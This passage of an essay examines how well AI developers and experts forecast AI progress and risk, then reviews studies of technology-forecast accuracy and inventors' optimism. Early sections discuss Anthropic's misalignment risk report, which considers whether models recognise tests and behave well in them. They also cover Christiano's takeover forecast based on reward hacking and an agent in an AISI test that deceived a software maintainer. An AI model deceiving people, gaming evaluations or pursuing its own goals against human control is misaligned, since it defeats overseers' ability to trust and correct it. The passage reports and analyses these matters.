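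Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with four claims. Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". If any of the first three claims is wrong, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the damage.

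The argument about unnoticed misalignment is the most fragile, because Anthropic bases its conclusion of "very unlikely" on four weaker findings. For example, it judges such misalignment "unlikely" from experience with earlier models and "somewhat unlikely" from what it knows of its training methods. Several moderate reasons can support a strong conclusion, but only if they do not all fail together. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several of the findings at once. Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the report's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

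In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

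The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would have given it whether the danger was small or large. Yandell Henderson raised the same problem about leaded petrol in 1925, when he objected that ordinary doctors would miss most slight cases of poisoning.

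METR agreed because a badly misaligned model that can't do much is fairly safe. That argument gives little reassurance about later models because it weakens as models become more capable, whereas better safeguards would continue to help.

The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to judge it, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The concern is fair, but the reviewers called Anthropic's case far from adequate, which they would be very unlikely to do if they wanted to please the company.

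Nobody can yet tell how accurate Anthropic's forecast is, because a year without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome whether the risk were one in a thousand or one in ten. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised risk claims that others could test.

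### Hinton and Christiano against LeCun

In November 2026, two of AI's pioneers gave a much more alarming forecast at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton said that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that neural networks becoming more intelligent than people would be good. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

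The main lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argues that this training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as trying to help. As models become more capable, he says, they find more unintended ways to raise the score, and people become less able to notice.

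Christiano predicted "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

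A week later, he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A 10% risk each year for three years comes to 27% (1 − 0.9³), well below a coin flip. The two figures are still compatible, because he expects much of the risk to come later and because the coin-flip estimate applies only if nobody slows down.

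If no takeover happens by November 2027, Christiano's 10% forecast will score 0.01 on the simple Brier scale, barely different from the 0 that a flat denial will score. If one does happen, scoring the forecasts will hardly matter. His claim that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slows down, will be easier to check. Even if that forecast scores well, it would not settle the question of takeover, since a forecasting tournament found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on extinction.

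Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton, rejects nearly all of this. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models only learn patterns in text and lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, so enlarging them will not produce superintelligence. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, which he thinks evolved in social animals for reasons that do not apply to machines. He believes engineers will make future systems safe by building limits into their goals, just as they gradually made jet engines reliable. At the end of 2025 he left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to build a different kind of system.

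Events in 2026 have weakened LeCun's argument about language models. Systems built on them have proved major open conjectures and planned their way through a hardened test network, though nobody was actively defending it. He can correctly reply that mathematics and computer networks are tidier than the physical world, but an AI system could do a great deal of damage through computer networks alone.

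LeCun's point about dominance does not quite answer Christiano, whose argument doesn't require a system to want power, only to treat people as obstacles to some other goal. The agent that deceived a software maintainer in AISI's test, for example, was trying to complete a hacking exercise. That is far from taking over the world, and the two men disagree mainly about whether engineers will correct such behaviour before it becomes dangerous. Engineers improved jet engines, LeCun's example, by studying crashes and trying again, but Christiano fears an AI failure after which nobody could try again.

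### Do warnings and reassurances serve the company?

Some critics think developers issue warnings as advertising, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. After Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign, LeCun accused it of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence.

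It is reasonable to suspect that such warnings are publicity, but the GPT-2 and Astra warnings served OpenAI's publicity about equally well, and only one of them described an immediate danger. An outside test distinguished them much better than guessing at motives would have. Some warnings have also been expensive to act on. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei listed safety measures that cost Anthropic business, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the removal of Anthropic's promise to slow down on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's measures were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take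 several of them.

There is better evidence that self-interest affects reassurances. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible, but it left out the most important doubt. Calvin also pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". That explanation could not account for AISI's tests, where internet access was deliberate. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

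Customers can also learn little from an accurate reassurance. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, and a determined attacker can try more than once. The figure does not measure OpenAI's other protections, such as account monitoring.

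Yet Anthropic has also published much that damages its own case. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

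The table sorts the main statements by whether they served the person or company that made them.

| Statement | Speaker | Did it serve the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 is too risky to release in full | OpenAI, 2019 | Partly: it drew attention but angered researchers |
| Astra may have Critical cyber ability | OpenAI, 2026 | Partly: it advertised the model but justified stricter limits |
| AI has not yet doubled the pace of research | Anthropic, 2026 | Yes |
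| Misalignment risk has risen from very low to low | Anthropic, 2026 | No |
| Claude entered real companies' systems | Anthropic, 2026 | No |
| Developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now | Christiano, 2026 | No, as a board member of OpenAI's foundation |
| Smarter neural networks may not be good for people | Hinton, 2026 | No: it casts doubt on his life's work |
| Language models will not lead to superintelligence | LeCun, 2026 | Yes: his company is building an alternative |

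Christiano argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have such weak security that a rival could steal any improvement, and that fixing this would take months. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. He has spent much of his career on the danger he describes, so he has a professional stake in others taking it seriously.

A statement against the speaker's interest is more likely to be sincere, but it can still be wrong. For example, Hinton had little to gain in 2016 by telling hospitals to stop training radiologists, but he was wrong.

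## How often technology forecasts come true, and whether insiders do better

To measure how often people who know a technology well misjudge its future, researchers have to collect many forecasts, regardless of how they turned out, and score them all by one rule. Individual cases like Hinton's can't show this. A few researchers have done it with old forecasts. More recently, others have asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions and waited to see what happened.

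### Four collections of old forecasts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was not related to it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

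The finding on expertise is evidence against originators having an advantage in forecasting, but it doesn't settle the question. Specialists in a technology didn't necessarily create it, and a real advantage can be too small for a study to detect. Pool judged the telephone's builders more favourably, but he had picked a technology that succeeded.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from various scientific fields rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower (method described in Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

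The judges rated about 45% of the forecasts as correct. They gave the highest ratings to forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than about half in any other field, including transport, health and defence.

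Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker than a 90–95% chance, since they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they called a further 25 "less likely" possibilities even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a chance of 83%, so they must have thought the original hundred more likely than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every forecast a 50% chance.

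*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two affected its accuracy. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, forecasts that relied on experts had the largest number of events that eventually happened. The researchers inferred that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Herbert Simon's forecast about chess and Dario Amodei's about code fit this pattern, because both men got the event roughly right and the date wrong. But the study's forecasts put events too late as often as too early, whereas the famous AI pioneers nearly always put them too early.

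The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten experienced Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested such a system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, and partly correct forecasts earned partial credit.

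The average score was 76%, and 81% of the forecasts were at least half true. Counting every forecast that pointed to a promising area of research raises the figure to 89%, but that measure is very generous, since research can look promising for decades without producing a weapon. Forecasts about information again did best. Those about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 87%, compared with 65% for those about weapons, vehicles and armour.

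Kott and Perconti declined to compare the forecasters with one another, partly because one was writing fiction. The forecasters disagreed about laser weapons. Two expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and a third expected none on aircraft or ground vehicles.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
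|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | By Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Events with a predicted year | Happened close to that year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |

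Kott and Perconti describe their 76% as far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. Much of the gap may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted interval. An event predicted for ten years ahead had to happen between seven and thirteen years out, so the forecast failed if the event happened at five years. Kott and Perconti would have counted that forecast as a success, because they asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline.

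Whether Simon's chess forecast counts as a success depends on the scoring rule. It came true in 1997, thirty years late, so it clearly fails by the rule of Fye and colleagues. It would be a success if judged only on whether it eventually came true, which seems to be how Wise judged the predictions in his study.

The forecasts also differed in difficulty. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so predicting that business would use them widely was much safer than predicting human hibernation. A forecaster can raise their success rate just by making safer predictions. Muehlhauser noted that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the hundred innovations were, so there is no baseline for the 45%.

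A high success rate can look less impressive when compared with chance. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which forecasters in 1981 predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years. The forecasters were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

The researchers also chose which forecasts to score. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats from the rest. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters did not mention, so under their rule Moore's omission of the microprocessor would not have lowered his score.

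Comparing forecasts within a single study is safer, because the same judges applied the same rule. In three of the four studies, forecasts about computers or information did better than the rest. Albright argues that forecasters could extend existing trends, since computing power had been rising and its cost falling for years before 1967. Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data. If Albright is right, AI capabilities should be fairly predictable wherever somebody has measured a trend in them. Simon and Marvin Minsky had no such trend to extend, which may be why their work on computers did not help their forecasts.

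### Tetlock's experts

None of these studies asked experts and outsiders the same questions before the outcome was known. Philip Tetlock did, but about politics. In the 1980s, he noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war, and he wondered what "expert" could mean if they could differ so much (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

Over nearly two decades, Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of thousands of possible events. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that specialists forecast hardly any better in their own subject than well-informed people from other fields, and that simple rules that extended recent trends beat nearly all of them. People who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This may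 make some originators worse forecasters, since they often have one big idea and have staked their careers on it.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament. Sarma and colleagues report that scoring the forecasts made it possible to identify people and methods that clearly beat the baselines. The best forecasters became the first superforecasters. They had earned their reputation on questions about world affairs, mostly less than a year ahead, so it was unclear whether they could also forecast technology.

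### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

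Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants. Subject knowledge and forecasting skill therefore each helped a great deal, and by about the same amount.

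On AI the experts did better, though not well. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
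| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts rated these outcomes about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to miss all of them. The table therefore shows something closer to one forecasting error than four independent ones.

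In climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 by the superforecasters and $3.50 by the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million by the superforecasters and 0.60 million by the experts. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, and were closer to the truth there because the field sped up. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge.

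Individual participants of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

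Experts gave AI a much higher chance of causing human extinction than superforecasters did, and months of argument barely changed either group's estimates. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between that accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. These data therefore don't justify dismissing either the alarmed or the unworried participants as bad forecasters.

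Superforecasters had already shown the same weakness in judging AI in a smaller contest, for which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores, the superforecasters by the most. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate. This suggests that knowing the field helped the researchers learn from the unexpected progress, even if it had not helped them predict it.

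### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a larger group for monthly forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this effort to record what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The panel started with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists.

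The industry professionals' forecasts did not stand out from those of the other experts. The institute compared the expert groups two at a time on each question about AI progress and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of questions, expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Individual experts disagreed with one another much more than the groups did. The most optimistic quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the most sceptical quarter gave it no more than 30%.

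This similarity between groups is surprising, because the heads of frontier developers made forecasts that were far from the panel's. The table compares some of their 2025 forecasts with the panel's from the same year.

| Subject | Frontier developers | The panel's experts | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OpenAI: "very small discoveries" in 2026 | 60% chance of substantial help with a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Already happened |
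| General ability | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | 23% of the panel would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030 | Powerful AI had not arrived |
| Jobs | Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years | White-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030 | Unemployment was 4.0% |

The institute asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each description of the world in 2030, and 23% was their answer for rapid progress. Early reports treated that figure as a probability, and the institute later corrected its wording. Nobody can work out from the answer how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

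The developers and the panel both underestimated progress in mathematics. The panel's forecast about jobs has been closer than Amodei's so far, but both forecasts extend years into the future.

### How fast events overtook the panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year at 80% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this figure alongside the usual one at 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because a model can succeed that often only on easier tasks. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for December of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

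On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and represented more than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected over eight months.

The panel probably erred by extending an old trend. Its forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Progress had sped up since 2024, but it was unclear at the time whether the faster pace would last. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the recent doubling time in METR's November update was roughly 3.6 months. If the 80% figure grew that fast, it would reach between seven and eight hours by the end of 2026. The panel's median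 expert expected it to reach eight hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

Extending a trend therefore requires judgment, because the forecaster has to decide which years to include. Measurements of AI capabilities have also become less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her January forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By early March, a model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But METR's test had so few long tasks that the true figure for that model could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

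Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, made the broadest comparison so far in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and he thought only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

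Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026.

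Commercial forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Todd's scoring is informal. He chose the questions, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to stress that others underestimated progress. His conclusion also seems to conflict with jessicata's finding that most forecasts about 2025 overestimated progress. Both can be right, because she graded public predictions, which tend to be bolder, while much of his evidence comes from surveys.

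The panel also asked superforecasters about forecasting itself. In February 2026, the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the institute's forecasting benchmark, ForecastBench, by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report was less bullish than the summary. In July, the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The 2028 forecast was for AI to pull ahead, so it may still prove right, but progress looks faster than the superforecasters expected, even in the subject they know best.

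### What this evidence can show about originators

Most of the experts in these studies are not originators. Only 20 of the panel's original 340 or so members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and presumably not all of those 20 helped build a frontier model. An economist who studies automation is an expert on the panel but would be an outsider under the definition used for the phonograph and the telephone. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of AI experts with non-experts cannot provide the missing evidence on originators, because it relied on a misread spreadsheet.

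The panel therefore can't show whether the people who build frontier models forecast better than everyone else. It suggests that working in the AI industry is not enough to make someone expect what Altman and Amodei expect. The two men may know more than an ordinary industry professional, because they see unreleased models and plan the spending on the next ones. But optimists may be more likely to start AI companies, and founders have an incentive to impress investors. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

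Since 2021, the people closest to AI have generally expected its capabilities to advance fastest, and their forecasts have usually been closer to what happened than those of superforecasters. The same bias towards expecting fast progress would have made their forecasts less accurate if AI had stalled, as it did for the climate experts. A fair test would need a period when AI progressed more slowly than the trend, and there has not been one since these forecasting contests began.

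The evidence does not show that originators have such an advantage in predicting effects. Wise found effects harder to predict than technical change, and forecasters with no special access to frontier models have so far predicted employment more accurately than Amodei or Altman. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance that he will at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

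## Why originators misjudge their inventions

Inside knowledge, optimism and commercial interest could each explain why the heads of AI companies expect faster progress than other experts do. Researchers have studied all three in other fields where the outcomes are known. Originators also have to guess at things they can't work out from technical knowledge, such as what customers and courts will do.

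### Entrepreneurs and inventors

Much of the evidence on founders' optimism goes back to *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988), a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most of them by starting the business themselves. On average, the owners put their own odds of success at 8.1 out of 10, but gave any business like theirs only 5.9. A third put their own odds at 10 out of 10. In earlier studies, between 50% and 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands within five years.

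The comparison with those studies is loose, because a business that changes hands may have been a success, and many of these owners had already survived for a year. The stronger evidence is that the owners' confidence had almost nothing to do with their preparation. Cooper and colleagues found that nine factors earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds the owners gave themselves. The survey doesn't measure how confident the owners were before they committed themselves, and people tend to exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it.

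Inventors are much less likely to succeed. In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Astebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions by independent Canadian inventors. Only 7–9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. About 30 of the 1,091 inventions, or roughly one in 36, therefore made a profit.

These figures alone don't prove that inventors are too optimistic. An inventor could judge the odds correctly and still want a chance at one of the six big prizes, just as people buy lottery tickets knowing that they will probably lose. Someone who had invested in all the inventions would have earned 11.4% a year, which is less than the long-run return on high-risk shares but still a gain. Astebro reports in *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors* that inventors who reached the market gained about as much as established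 firms, at about an eighth of the development cost.

A later study by Astebro and two colleagues, *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, gives better evidence of optimism. It found that inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident than the general population. All the inventors had been advised to stop by a highly reliable source, yet 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. The optimists among them spent 166% more than the pessimists. Most inventors did stop spending money, however, so optimism did not make them ignore bad news.

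### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo explained such errors in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster who takes the inside view considers the plan at hand, the obstacles to it and how to overcome them. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of these details and looks at how similar cases turned out, which amounts to starting from a base rate.

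Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the work took eight years. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how other such teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought of this when he made his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's.

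The inside view goes wrong partly because a plan describes one way for things to go well and omits most of the ways they could go badly. The inside view also relies on the forecaster's own experience, which may be unusual. In *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, an interviewee describes a family doctor with an interest in back pain who sees up to three patients with it a week. The doctor multiplies by five to account for his partners and expects fifteen. But his partners see only about one each, because the other patients with back pain come to him, so the true figure is about half his estimate.

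*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters. The researchers asked the leaders of newly registered medical trials to estimate the probability of three events in their own trials, and 740 replied. The table compares their Brier scores, where lower is better, with the scores from predicting the base rate for every trial.

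| Event | Leaders' average forecast | How often it happened | Leaders' score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main result favoured the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The trial recruited as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The trial closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The last row shows what the outside view can add. Of 7,327 other trials from the same years, 27.3% had closed on time. Suppose a forecaster knew nothing about any particular trial and simply answered 27.3% every time. The event happened in 13.4% of cases, so the score would be:

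0.134 × (1 − 0.273)² + 0.866 × (0 − 0.273)² ≈ 0.14

The leaders did much worse than that, and worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Even the base rate was too optimistic, probably because it left out trials that were still running when the researchers counted.

A leader may have good reasons to expect her own trial to beat the base rate. But moving from 27.3% to 72.2% raises the odds from about 0.38 to about 2.6, so she would need evidence about seven times as common among punctual trials as among late ones. The leaders had no evidence that strong. When Benjamin and colleagues compared trials that closed on time with trials that did not, the punctual trial's leader had given the higher probability only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

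The leaders gave estimates that were too high, but they could partly tell good prospects from bad. In the same comparison for the main result, the leader of the successful trial had been the more confident of the two about three times in four.

Only about one in six of the invited leaders took part, and they had no reward for accuracy, so some may have wanted to sound confident. The cause is also uncertain, because in another study the researchers cite, neurologists working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Owning a project may therefore distort forecasts of its schedule more than forecasts of whether the idea is sound.

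The outside view also depends on choosing the right comparison, which makes Kahneman and Lovallo's advice hardest to follow for the inventions that matter most. Clinical trials are easy to compare because there are thousands of them and they resemble one another. A new technology could be compared with all inventions, few of which reach the market, or with the products of rich companies, which usually do.

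### Optimists choose to build

A group of builders can be too hopeful even if every one of them judges honestly. Suppose 100 engineers consider working on a technology that has a 30% chance of success. Their mistakes cancel out: 20 put the chance at 10%, 20 at 20%, 20 at 30%, 20 at 40% and 20 at 50%. Joining the project means leaving a good job, so only those who put the chance at 40% or more join.

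| Group | Engineers | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who considered the project | 100 | 30% |
| Those who join | 40 | 45% |
| Those who stay away | 60 | 20% |

The builders' average estimate is one and a half times the true chance, even though nobody lied or was careless. Asking more builders doesn't help, because they were all selected in the same way. If founding the company takes more conviction than joining it, the founder will come from the group that said 50%. Selection also makes the average estimate among people who stayed away too low, so an investor who consults only critics will be misled in the other direction.

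Real groups show the expected pattern, though its cause is hard to prove. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technology, cites an analysis of large expert surveys in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a technology tended to be more optimistic than those who claimed to know less. The early dates AGI researchers give for AGI also fit the pattern. In both cases, the optimists may have known more. The example assumes that everyone's information is equally good. If the people who join have seen promising results that the others have not, 45% may be nearer the truth than 30%.

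Selection probably affects founders more than their employees. Starting a company in 2015 to build general AI took unusual confidence, but someone can join the same company today for the salary. That would fit the gap between forecasts by the heads of AI companies and those by ordinary professionals in the industry.

### Musk's driverless cars

Originators may also gain when people believe their forecasts. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has made more than thirty dated forecasts about self-driving cars since 2013. Tesla developed the system whose progress he was predicting, though it did not build the first driverless car. The table lists some of these forecasts and their status in early December 2026.

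| Made | Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy | About 2018 | No |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | No |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | No |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive themselves more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | No |
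| January 2025 | A paid driverless service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Opened on time, but with a safety monitor in the car |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas "operating fully autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | About 2,000 authorised in Texas, the main market |
| July 2025 | Driverless rides available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | No |
| December 2026 | Driverless software that works "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

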